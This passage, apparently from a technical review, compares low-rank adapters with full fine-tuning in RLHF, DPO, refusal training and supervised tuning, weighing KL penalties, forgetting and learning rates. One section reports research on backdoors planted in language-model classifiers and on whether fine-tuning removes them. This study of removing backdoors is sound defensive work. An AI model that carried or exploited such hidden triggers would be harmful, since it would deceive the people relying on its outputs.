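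They did not run PPO with full fine-tuning, because of its cost. They conclude that PPO with adapters improves on full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned models in that comparison were trained with SFT, so their results do not show what the rank limit contributed.

### LLaMA 7B with and without the penalty

The Amherst group used AlpacaFarm (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of data, code and trained models for research on human feedback. It is built around a panel of language models that imitates human judges. The panel compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the model's win rate is the share of its responses that the panel prefers. The panel agreed with the majority of human judges 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a single human.

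Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, reused the SFT and reward models released by Dubois and colleagues and redid only the PPO stage. They trained LLaMA 7B with adapters of rank 8 and α = 64, applied only to the four projection matrices of each attention layer (query, key, value and output). Training needed two GPUs, compared with eight for full fine-tuning. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.02, subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token, and ran every setting three times.

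Sun and colleagues' baseline was the fully tuned PPO model from AlpacaFarm, whose penalty used a clamped version of k1, max(0, log π − log π0). Clamping sets negative values to zero, which makes the estimate less noisy but too high. At π* in the two-answer case, the clamped average is 0.50 nats and the true KL is 0.33. They tried this penalty, the estimators k1, k2 and k3, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average of the KL divergences of π and π0 from their midpoint), and no penalty. The win rates for their own models are from step 100, after which most settings stopped improving.

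| Weights trained in PPO | Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (SFT model) | – | 37.0 |
| All (released model) | clamped k1 | 46.7 |
| Adapter | clamped k1 | 47.5 |
| Adapter | k1 | 46.7 |
| Adapter | k2 | 47.1 |
| Adapter | k3 | 49.0 |
| Adapter | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8 |
| Adapter | none | 48.2 |
| Adapter | none, but 50% dropout | 48.4 |

Removing the penalty clearly did no large harm, but the finer ranking is less certain. The standard error over the three runs, never more than 0.3 points, leaves out variation from the choice of instructions, because every run was evaluated on the same 805. Dubois and colleagues report an error of about 1.8 points for a single PPO model, which is what randomly sampling 805 instructions would produce. Some of that error cancels when two models answer the same instructions, but a gap of 0.7 points between the penalized and unpenalized adapters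 is still too small to count as an improvement.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is even looser, because it rests on a single released model that had trained for the equivalent of 40 of Sun and colleagues' steps, while theirs trained for 100. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work on PPO with LLaMA 7B as finding that adapters "match or even slightly outperform" full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' results are compatible with that finding, but they cannot establish that adapters do better than full fine-tuning.

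Jensen–Shannon may also have scored high simply because it penalized large departures from π0 much less. In the version that Sun and colleagues used, the penalty for one token cannot exceed ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats, however improbable the token was under π0, while the clamped k1 penalty has no upper limit. β was fixed at 0.02 for every penalty, so it did not compensate for this difference. Finding out whether the form of the penalty matters or only its strength would require tuning β separately for each.

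### How far the unpenalized policy drifted

Sun and colleagues mention the win rates in the abstract of the Amherst paper, but not the drift. They measured drift by computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary for 28,000 tokens from the evaluation data. The KL rose steadily under every penalty, and faster without one. By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL was about six times that of the policy trained with the standard k1 penalty.

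So the adapter did not replace the KL penalty. If the rank limit had kept the policy near π0, removing the penalty should have barely changed the KL.

Similar win rates are not evidence against this, because on Gao and colleagues' curve the same true reward occurs on both sides of the peak. A policy has 90 percent of the maximum gain when its KL is either 0.35 or 2.2 times the KL at the peak. Two such policies would look equally good in an evaluation, although one would have more than six times the KL of the other, whatever the values of a and b. Nobody fitted the curve to Sun and colleagues' runs, so this shows only that equally good policies can differ sixfold in KL.

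Sun and colleagues' own plots have the same general shape. Win rates climbed quickly with KL, peaked between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and then declined. Over a 200-token response, that is roughly 10 to 24 nats. Unpenalized runs still reached win rates of 47 to 49 percent, but Sun and colleagues advise stopping early, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest with or without an adapter.

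In a further run with a rank-8 adapter, Sun and colleagues reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that the policy earned reward for moving away from π0. The reward model's score had grown in proportion to the square root of the KL up to about 0.16 nats per token. The reversed penalty pushed the policy past that point, and the score levelled off or fell. The adapter had the same rank and was applied to the same matrices as before, so neither restriction explains why the other runs stayed in the range where the score rose with KL.

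In this experiment, changing the scaling factor α affected the win rate far more than removing the KL penalty. The win rate was about 6 points lower with α = 1, the software's default, than with α = 64, while removing the penalty moved it by less than a point. α controls the size of the update without changing the rank, and, as Hu and colleagues had noted, changing it works much like changing the learning rate.

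### Factual accuracy

The paper's most favourable evidence for adapters concerns something closer to forgetting. Sun and colleagues asked the models for short biographies of 183 people and scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into separate factual claims and computes the share that are correct.

| Model | Correct claims (%) | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
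| SFT model, before PPO | 39.7 | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, clamped k1 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 248 |
| Adapter, KL penalty | 39.4 | 26.7 | 171 |
| Adapter, Jensen–Shannon | 38.2 | 30.7 | 199 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 38.4 | 33.9 | 218 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the adapter with a KL penalty lowered it by 0.3. Part of this gap could come from length. The fully tuned model wrote the longest biographies, and a model that writes twice as much about an obscure person has to go beyond the few facts it has learned well. But length cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the unpenalized adapter made nearly as many claims as the fully tuned model and was still 3.9 points more accurate.

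This favours the adapter, and removing the penalty reduced its advantage by only one point. However, the percentages make all the PPO models look better than the number of false claims does. Multiplying the averages gives about 12 false claims per biography before PPO, 21 for the unpenalized adapter and 24 for full fine-tuning. As with the win rates, the comparison is also weak because the fully tuned model is a single run by other researchers, with a different number of steps. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have kept its accuracy too.

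### The missing control

Sun and colleagues proposed that the adapter regularizes training implicitly because most of the model stays frozen, including the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), the embeddings and the normalization layers. They wrote that this "already discourages large deviations from the reference policy in parameter space". In support, they cited earlier work that found less overfitting on scarce data with other methods that train few parameters.

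Testing whether the adapter can regularize in place of the KL penalty requires full fine-tuning and adapter runs, each with and without the penalty. Sun and colleagues ran adapters both ways and used a model trained by others for full fine-tuning with the penalty. They lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning without it, an experiment they call critical to their hypothesis. If the fully tuned policy had collapsed without the penalty while the adapter policy had not, they would have had good evidence that the adapter was regularizing in the penalty's place. If neither had collapsed, the penalty would have been unnecessary at this β, with this reward model and for this many steps.

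There were reasons in 2023 to expect that both would hold up. Gao and colleagues had trained policies without a penalty and found no loss of true reward at a given KL. Dubois and colleagues trained their PPO models for up to 390 steps, but performance typically peaked very early, and they chose which model to keep by its win rate. They noted that the right KL coefficient, β, depends on when training stops. For a run that ends near its peak, a coefficient as small as 0.02 may have had little effect. Developers of reasoning models later dropped the penalty in some full fine-tuning runs as well. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) returned to the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning.

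Even a positive result would not have shown whether the low rank or the frozen feed-forward layers caused it, because Sun and colleagues imposed both restrictions at once and used only rank 8. To separate the two effects, one could train all the attention projections without a rank limit and keep the feed-forward layers frozen. Those projections hold about 2.1 billion of LLaMA 7B's weights, or roughly a third. One could also put low-rank adapters on every layer, as Santacroce and colleagues did.

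### A reward for length alone

A month later, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported a different result in *A Long Way to Go*, using a deliberately crude reward. They also trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and adapters, at rank 16. In one set of runs, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked when a response reached a target number of tokens. They trained with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and with none. A simulated panel then compared the results with the SFT model, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

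| Dataset | With penalty (%) | Without penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 56 | 53 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59 | 58 |
| RLCD (conversation) | 64 | 51 |

On the conversation data, nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the penalty was removed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a policy can easily reach a target length by repeating itself, but that repetitive text is improbable under π0, so the penalty steers the policy toward longer responses with more content. The rank-16 adapter alone did not have this effect. A replacement for the penalty would have to prevent this kind of failure, although few developers would deliberately use such a poor reward.

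They also varied the KL penalty with ordinary reward models. On WebGPT, the SFT model's responses averaged 100 tokens. PPO raised this to 230 with a coefficient of 0.04, but only to 120 with a coefficient of 0.12. Both runs used the same adapter, so the penalty could still change the policy substantially within the adapter's limits. The stronger penalty also made the responses slightly worse. The panel preferred them to those of standard PPO only 45 percent of the time.

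Their results also make the AlpacaFarm win rates harder to interpret. With a penalty, the length formula scored 56 percent on WebGPT and 64 percent on the conversation data, about the same as the learned reward model's 58 and 63. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated judges preferred the longer of two responses 64 percent of the time, and human judges 62 percent. In Sun and colleagues' test, the unpenalized adapter produced biographies 27 percent longer than those from the adapter with a KL penalty. If its answers to the 805 instructions were also longer, some of its 48.2 percent win rate may reflect length, which could have hidden a drop in quality of a point or two.

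## Alignment training with adapters and its cost to other abilities, 2023 to 2026

Sun and colleagues looked for lost abilities with only one test, the accuracy of short biographies. Other researchers have measured the cost of alignment training on a wider range of tasks. The usual name for this cost is the alignment tax, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces its study back to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. If J(π) is a model's score on some other ability, such as reasoning, the tax is

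J(π0) − J(π),

or zero if the score did not fall. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it this way for safety training. Like any measure of forgetting, the figure is only useful next to a measure of what the training achieved, in this case better alignment.

### Adapters and model averaging

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared adapters with several other ways of reducing the tax. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then aligned it using human judgments of helpful and harmless answers. For alignment, they mainly used rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selects the best response to each prompt, and the model trains on those before the next round. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French steadily worsened, while scores on common-sense questions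 rose at first and then fell.

To lower the tax, they tried early stopping, penalties on the distance from the starting weights, a penalty on changes in the outputs, adapters, and model averaging. Model averaging takes place after training and replaces the trained weights θ with

(1 − a)θ0 + aθ,

where a is between 0 and 1. All these methods reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. Model averaging gave the best trade-off overall.

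Averaging multiplies the whole weight change by a, which shrinks it without changing its rank, whereas an adapter limits only the rank. So in this experiment, limiting the size worked better than limiting the rank. The two can also be combined, since lowering α after training shrinks an adapter's update in the same way.

The results depended heavily on which layers had adapters. Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 512 with adapters on the feed-forward layers alone, and only rank 512 gave reasonable alignment. When they adapted the attention layers as well, rank 16 was enough. They chose the learning rate for rejection sampling from three candidates, but for the adapters they mention varying only the rank and the layers. Some of the weak results at low rank may therefore come from a learning rate that was too low for adapters.

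Lin and colleagues ran rejection sampling with full fine-tuning, then used the winning responses to train adapters on the starting model. This was supervised training on responses the adapter-trained models had not generated, so it gives little evidence of how an adapter would behave in an on-policy run.

Lin and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately, in PPO, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but model averaging was much more effective. With coefficients below 0.05, the policy trained with full fine-tuning collapsed before it reached its best reward, suddenly refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence. They remark in passing that adapters may reach a higher reward because they can train well where full fine-tuning collapses.

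This remark is relevant to full fine-tuning without a penalty, the control that Sun and colleagues could not run, but Lin and colleagues give no scores for it. They also found that the value model's loss jumped before or during each collapse, and that restarting with a fresh value model led to a much higher reward. If adapters did prevent collapses, they may have done so by making PPO more stable rather than by keeping the policy close to π0.

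### RLHF on larger models

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two methods on Google's own models. They put adapters on every attention projection of the policy and the value model, which meant training less than 0.1 percent of the weights for text tasks. Their algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, and its objective included a KL penalty, with β = 0.05 for the summarization tasks. A larger model judged the results. These are the scores for PaLM 2 S, the largest text model they trained:

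| Weights trained | Harmless answers (%) | Helpful answers (%) | Reddit summaries (%) | Message summaries (%) | Phone control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF (SFT model) | 75.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 77.7 |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Adapter, rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
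| All | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 |

The harmlessness column gives the share of answers judged harmless, and the phone column gives the share of actions judged correct. The other three columns give win rates against a baseline model.

Neither adapters nor full fine-tuning is consistently better. A rank-1 adapter was enough for harmlessness, but it gained nothing on phone control, where rank 16 gained 8.7 points. The main comparison slightly favors adapters because it sets the best of several ranks against one fully tuned model. Adapters did worse in some other settings. On Reddit summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model scored 48.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 31.7 percent with a rank-16 adapter. On questions about images, full fine-tuning raised Gemini Pro's accuracy by 5.5 points and the best adapter raised it by 3.9.

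Sidahmed and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for several of the reward models. For the harmlessness reward model, the best rate was 0.00001 with full fine-tuning and 20 times higher with adapters. For the Reddit policies, they give a single rate, 0.00001, chosen from five candidates. If both methods used it, the adapters may have trained too slowly to reach their best performance.

These experiments measured performance only on the tasks the models were trained on. They show that adapters can achieve much the same alignment gain as full fine-tuning, but not whether adapters do less harm to the models' other abilities. They also do not test whether an adapter can replace the KL penalty, which was part of the objective for both methods.

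### Adapters in DPO

DPO has no separate KL penalty, but its β comes from one. The derivation starts with the best policy under the penalty, π* = π0 exp(R/β)/Z, and solves for the reward:

R = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z.

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. With unlimited preference data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same π* as the penalty does. DPO therefore already restricts the model, and an adapter adds a second restriction.

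How much β limits the policy's shift depends on the data. In the two-answer case, the loss on a pair is −log σ(βs), where s is the shift in the logit gap. DPO assumes that people choose the better answer with probability σ(difference in reward), which is 73 percent for rewards of 1 and 0. The average loss is then lowest at s = 1/β, which is also where the KL penalty stops the policy. But if everyone prefers the better answer, the loss keeps falling as s grows, whatever the value of β. Preference datasets often contain one judgment per pair, so a flexible model can fit each judgment as if it were unanimous. A low rank might make it harder to fit thousands of pairs individually, but it would not stop the policy from widening the gaps it can fit.

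Direct comparisons of adapters and full fine-tuning under DPO are scarce. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) still listed the comparison as an open question for small models. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for biases in preference data, compares the two on a model with half a billion parameters. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers used ten times that rate. On two measures of how strongly DPO had amplified the bias, full fine-tuning scored 0.964 and 0.992, and the adapter scored 0.952 and 0.988. The KL was 0.037 with full fine-tuning and 0.038 with the adapter.

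So the two methods drifted equally far when their learning rates gave them the same effect. This is good evidence that adapters do not automatically reduce drift, but it comes from one random seed on a very small model, and a rank well below 32 might give a different result.

Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, measured alignment and other abilities in more than 300 experiments on 7-billion-parameter models. They trained only adapters, using ordinary LoRA and a lower-memory version. After searching over ranks and values of α, they used rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.0002 for SFT, and rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for DPO. The table shows results for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version after training on the harmlessness half of BeaverTails, a safety dataset. MMLU tests knowledge, BBH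 tests reasoning, and a higher toxicity score is better.

| Starting model | Training | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 59.0 | 39.5 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 58.3 | 40.9 | 1.86 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 59.0 | 40.2 | −3.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | 53.5 | 38.5 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 51.8 | 36.6 | 1.98 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 52.9 | 39.2 | 3.52 |

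No score for knowledge or reasoning fell by more than two points. Without fully fine-tuned models for comparison, we can't tell whether the adapters kept these drops small. The short training, at 700 steps, could also explain them. On the instruction-tuned model, DPO improved safety more than SFT did and reduced other abilities less, even though its adapter had a lower rank. The two runs also used different learning rates and loss functions, so rank may not have affected the results.

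DPO left the original Mistral-7B's MMLU score unchanged but worsened its toxicity score, which fell far below its starting value and reached −9.4 after training on the helpfulness data. Neither β nor the adapter prevented this, and a test of retained abilities alone would have missed it. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that a model without instruction tuning judges harmlessness too poorly for DPO to work.

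*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes much tighter restrictions. Rank-8 adapters covered the attention matrices in only 8 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, or 0.034 percent of the weights. The objective combined DPO (β = 0.5) with a term that kept the preferred responses probable. Training lasted 180 steps on 549 pairs. The model still showed what the subtitle calls "task-selective capability loss".

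The reference policy in that experiment was the model after SFT. DPO continued training the same adapter that SFT had trained, so the total change from the original model had a rank of at most 8, but β restrained only the change made after SFT.

### Refusal training and the safety tax

Adapters have done best in refusal training, where a model learns to turn down harmful requests. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often become less safe as they learn to reason, so developers add a round of safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this training weakens other abilities. They used full fine-tuning on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes through 1,000 examples. Of their two datasets, DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal,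 while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before it had learned to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points but left many more harmful answers. In a second reasoning model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues think this may be because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the text resembled what the model would have written itself. The choice of data can evidently have a large effect on how much ability is lost, even without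 an adapter.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the DirectRefusal training on three DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They compared five passes of full fine-tuning over the data with ten passes of training rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers, and tested the models after every pass. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning close to its original level on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Some scores fell slightly, such as coding in the 14-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model improved slightly.

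Their explanation is that refusing requires changing only a few directions, and that full fine-tuning also changes many others that reasoning depends on. They measured the stable rank of the full fine-tuning updates. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one, and is roughly the number of strong directions in the matrix. It was between 40 and 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model.

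Among the ranks tested, rank 1 gave the best trade-off on competition mathematics and nearly the best on science questions. Within the feed-forward layers, adapting only the up-projection, the matrix that expands each token's representation, worked as well as adapting all three matrices and worked better on coding. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked better than adapting 16 early or late ones, so an adapter's location can affect the tax even at rank 1.

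It is less clear whether the comparison was fair to full fine-tuning. The published curves show how each method's trade-off changes with the number of passes over the data, but not with the learning rate. Huang and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the highest rate Lin and colleagues tried in rejection sampling. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate, or stopped partway through the first pass, might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability.

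Xue and Mirzasoleiman's mathematical model suggests the same doubt. In it, an old task and a new task are linear maps that use separate directions of the input. The new task's training data contain faint noise along the old task's directions, and the old map turns that noise into small errors. Full fine-tuning therefore erases the old map completely if it runs until the loss stops falling. An adapter corrects the largest errors first. If the new task needs r₁ directions and the adapter has rank r, only the r − r₁ spare directions erase parts of the old map. The loss on the old task is then at most about

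C(r − r₁)/m,

where m is the stable rank of the old map and C is the loss of a model that has forgotten it entirely and always answers zero. If the old ability used 100 equally strong directions, one spare rank would cost 1 percent of C. If it used only one, a single spare rank could destroy it.

The contrast depends on how long full fine-tuning runs. Suppose the new task's signal has 100 times the variance of the noise. By the time gradient descent has removed 99 percent of the error in the new task's weights, it has erased only about 4.5 percent of the old map, and the loss on the old task is about 0.2 percent of C. Early stopping would therefore protect the old ability well, even in the model Xue and Mirzasoleiman built to explain the adapters' success.

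The formula predicts that adapters protect complex abilities better than simple ones. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and measured how well it still followed instructions. The adapters no longer gave a good trade-off. That fits the prediction, but this model was also much smaller than the others, so its size may explain the result instead.

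### Faults that survive adapter training

Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. One example is a backdoor, a hidden association that an attacker trains into a model so that it gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain signal. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors, using combinations of three models, two kinds of backdoor and three text classification tasks. The backdoors still worked on 84 to 100 percent of inputs containing the signal after adapter training, compared with 9 to 100 percent after full fine-tuning. On one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, full fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoors.

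Other researchers had blamed the adapters' low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a linear classifier, they prove that the backdoor stops working once the update is multiplied by more than

(ρ₁/ρ₂) × (σ₀/σ₁).

σ₀ and σ₁ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update, respectively. ρ₁ measures the strength of the backdoor, and ρ₂, which must be positive, measures how much more the update favours the correct answer than it reacts to the signal. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal and σ₀ is 50 times σ₁, the update must be made more than 50 times larger. The formula does not include the rank.

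Luong and Chen then scaled up adapters they had already trained. The backdoor kept working at small and moderate scales but failed abruptly at larger ones. Scaling does not change the rank, so low rank alone cannot explain why the backdoor survived. Very large scales also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. A modified training method produced stronger updates that overlapped less with the original weights' main directions, and it worked better. For RoBERTa on film reviews, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7 to 6.5 percent without lowering accuracy. It was less reliable on the grammar task, where one backdoor still worked 75 percent of the time.

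These models were classifiers, most of them small, and many already did well on the task before fine-tuning. They had little left to learn, which would tend to keep their adapter updates small. A harder task or a higher learning rate might have produced stronger updates and removed more of the backdoor. For the same reason, a weak update that leaves a backdoor intact may also preserve abilities that people want to keep.

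A KL penalty has a similar drawback. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the ideal penalized policy π* is identical to π0 on that prompt. A backdoor that the training prompts never activate would therefore survive in π* for any value of β. Removing it would require training prompts that activate it and lower rewards for the resulting answers.

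## Forgetting in supervised fine-tuning: rank or learning rate, 2024 to 2026

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal experiments favoured adapters but left open whether full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would do as well. Researchers have come closer to answering this for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A 2024 comparison found that adapters learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning, and later papers often cite it as evidence that low rank protects a model's old abilities. In 2026, researchers who tried several learning rates for each method found that full fine-tuning could match or beat adapters at both learning the new task and keeping old abilities, at least on mathematics.

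Full fine-tuning can make any weight change that an adapter can, so the best possible fully tuned model is at least as good as the best possible adapter-tuned one. If adapters forget less in practice, it is because limiting the possible weight changes leads training to a less harmful one. The question is whether a lower learning rate would lead full fine-tuning to an equally harmless change.

### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

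Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-2-7B with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They trained the model separately on code and on mathematics, using both continued pre-training and instruction tuning. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it learned from written answers to roughly 110,000 programming questions or 395,000 mathematics questions.

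The study measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests, and with GSM8K. It measured forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Random guessing would give an average of about 33 percent.

At the usual ranks, the adapters learned less than the fully tuned model. After four passes over the code instructions, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8 percent of the HumanEval problems, the rank-64 adapter 41.7 percent, and the fully tuned model 47.0 percent. Only the rank-256 adapter did at least as well as the fully tuned model, at 49.8 percent. The adapters also forgot less. After 16 passes, the model with the rank-64 adapter scored 50.9 percent on the three older tests, while the fully tuned model had fallen to 41.4 percent, not far above guessing.

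For rank 256, the published results also allow a rough comparison between runs that learned about the same amount:

| Training data | Weights trained | Amount of training | New task (%) | Older tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | Adapter | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Code, raw text | All | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | Adapter | 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 |
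| Mathematics, raw text | All | 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Code, instructions | Adapter | 4 passes | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Code, instructions | All | 8 passes | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | Adapter | 4 passes | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics, instructions | All | 2 passes | 64.1 | 59.9 |

On code, the adapter forgot less for the same amount of learning. After instruction tuning, it scored 18.5 points higher than full fine-tuning on the older tests. Stopping full fine-tuning sooner would not have closed that gap, because its score had already dropped to 59.5 percent after one pass. On mathematics, full fine-tuning did slightly better than the rank-256 adapter after 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, scoring 29.3 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on the older tests. The results after training on mathematics instructions are closer than they appear in the table, since a rank-64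 adapter scored 62.4 percent on GSM8K and 60.8 percent on the older tests.

Biderman and colleagues concluded that adapters can offer the better trade-off for code, while full fine-tuning can offer the better one for mathematics. They also found it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

### The learning rates behind these results

The main experiments used one learning rate for each method in each setting, or in some cases one for each rank, after earlier tests of a range of rates. In a two-pass test, the best rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on the code instructions and 0.00001 on the mathematics instructions. Full fine-tuning forgot most on the code instructions, where its learning rate was five times higher if the main runs used the same rates.

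Full fine-tuning scored within 10 percent of its best result at two other learning rates on code and three on mathematics, while adapters came that close only at their best rate. If any of those other rates were lower than the best one, using it might have preserved much more of the model's old ability with only a small loss on the new task. The paper's trade-off curves show how results change with the amount of training but not with the learning rate.

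The learning rate also complicates the comparison between ranks. Biderman and colleagues halved the rate for the rank-256 adapter because it was unstable at the rate that suited ranks 16 and 64. After 16 passes over the code instructions, the rank-256 adapter had kept about as much as the rank-64 adapter (51.7 and 50.9 percent), although it had four times as many trainable parameters.

Their last dataset, Tülu-v2-mix, is the closest to alignment training. It contains about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code, and developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.000005 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for adapters. After two passes, the fully tuned model had retained slightly more, scoring 66.0 percent on the older tests, while the adapters scored between 64.9 and 65.3. It was also slightly ahead of every adapter on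 GSM8K, on a broad knowledge test and in conversation quality. By the sixth pass, however, its score on the older tests had dropped to 62.1 percent, while the rank-16 adapter scored 65.7.

With a low learning rate and two passes over a general instruction dataset, full fine-tuning caused less forgetting than the adapters did. The differences are about one point and come from single runs, but they don't support the idea that a developer needs a rank limit to avoid forgetting at this stage.

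### Other regularizers, variety of answers, and the rank of full updates

Biderman and colleagues also compared adapters with full fine-tuning that used weight decay or dropout, each at two strengths, on the code instructions. Full fine-tuning learned and forgot about as much with either method as without it, except that weight decay made results worse in the longest runs. The rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning with these methods and forgot much less.

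Both alternatives were designed to reduce overfitting, not to keep a model near its starting point, so the result doesn't show that adapters work better than a KL penalty, a penalty on distance from the starting weights, or a lower learning rate.

The same models also provided some evidence about drift. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. The original model produced the most, full fine-tuning the fewest, and adapters fell in between. They connected this to Sun and colleagues' suggestion that an adapter could replace the KL penalty, but they didn't measure the KL. They also warned that the count treats programs as distinct even if only their layout differs. In a separate test where sampling was more random, full fine-tuning was still more likely than the rank-256 adapter to solve a problem within a few dozen attempts, so its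 narrower range of answers had not made it less useful on this task.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also tests whether full fine-tuning produces low-rank changes without a rank constraint. The test subtracts the original weights from the fully tuned ones and counts the singular directions needed to account for 90 percent of the sum of squared singular values. One query matrix, 4,096 entries wide, needed more than 1,500. Across the model, the count was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter even at the earliest checkpoint, and it grew with further training.

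This can be consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that full updates after refusal training had a stable rank of only 40 to 100, because the two measures can give very different answers for the same matrix. An update with a few strong directions and thousands of weak ones can have a low stable rank and still count as high-rank by the other measure. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1. The squares add up to 4,195, so the stable rank is 4,195/100 ≈ 42, but it takes 3,677 directions to account for 90 percent of that sum.

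The weak directions may contribute little to the new task. Biderman and colleagues noted that adding faint random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values, and that a high-rank result doesn't rule out a low-rank solution. They ran this analysis only for continued pre-training on code, where adapters had fallen far behind. If the weak directions are mostly noise that harms old abilities, an adapter would help by excluding them, and a lower learning rate might help by shrinking them.

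### How testing one learning rate can mislead

A small example shows what is missing when each method has only one learning rate. Suppose that a larger gain on the new task always costs more old ability, and that the cost grows with the square of the gain:

loss of old ability = c × (gain on new task)².

Let c be 0.10 for full fine-tuning and 0.11 for an adapter, which gives full fine-tuning the better frontier. Each method uses three learning rates, and higher rates produce larger gains.

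| Learning rate | Full: gain | Full: loss | Adapter: gain | Adapter: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 10.0 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Middle | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Lowest | 6 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.8 |

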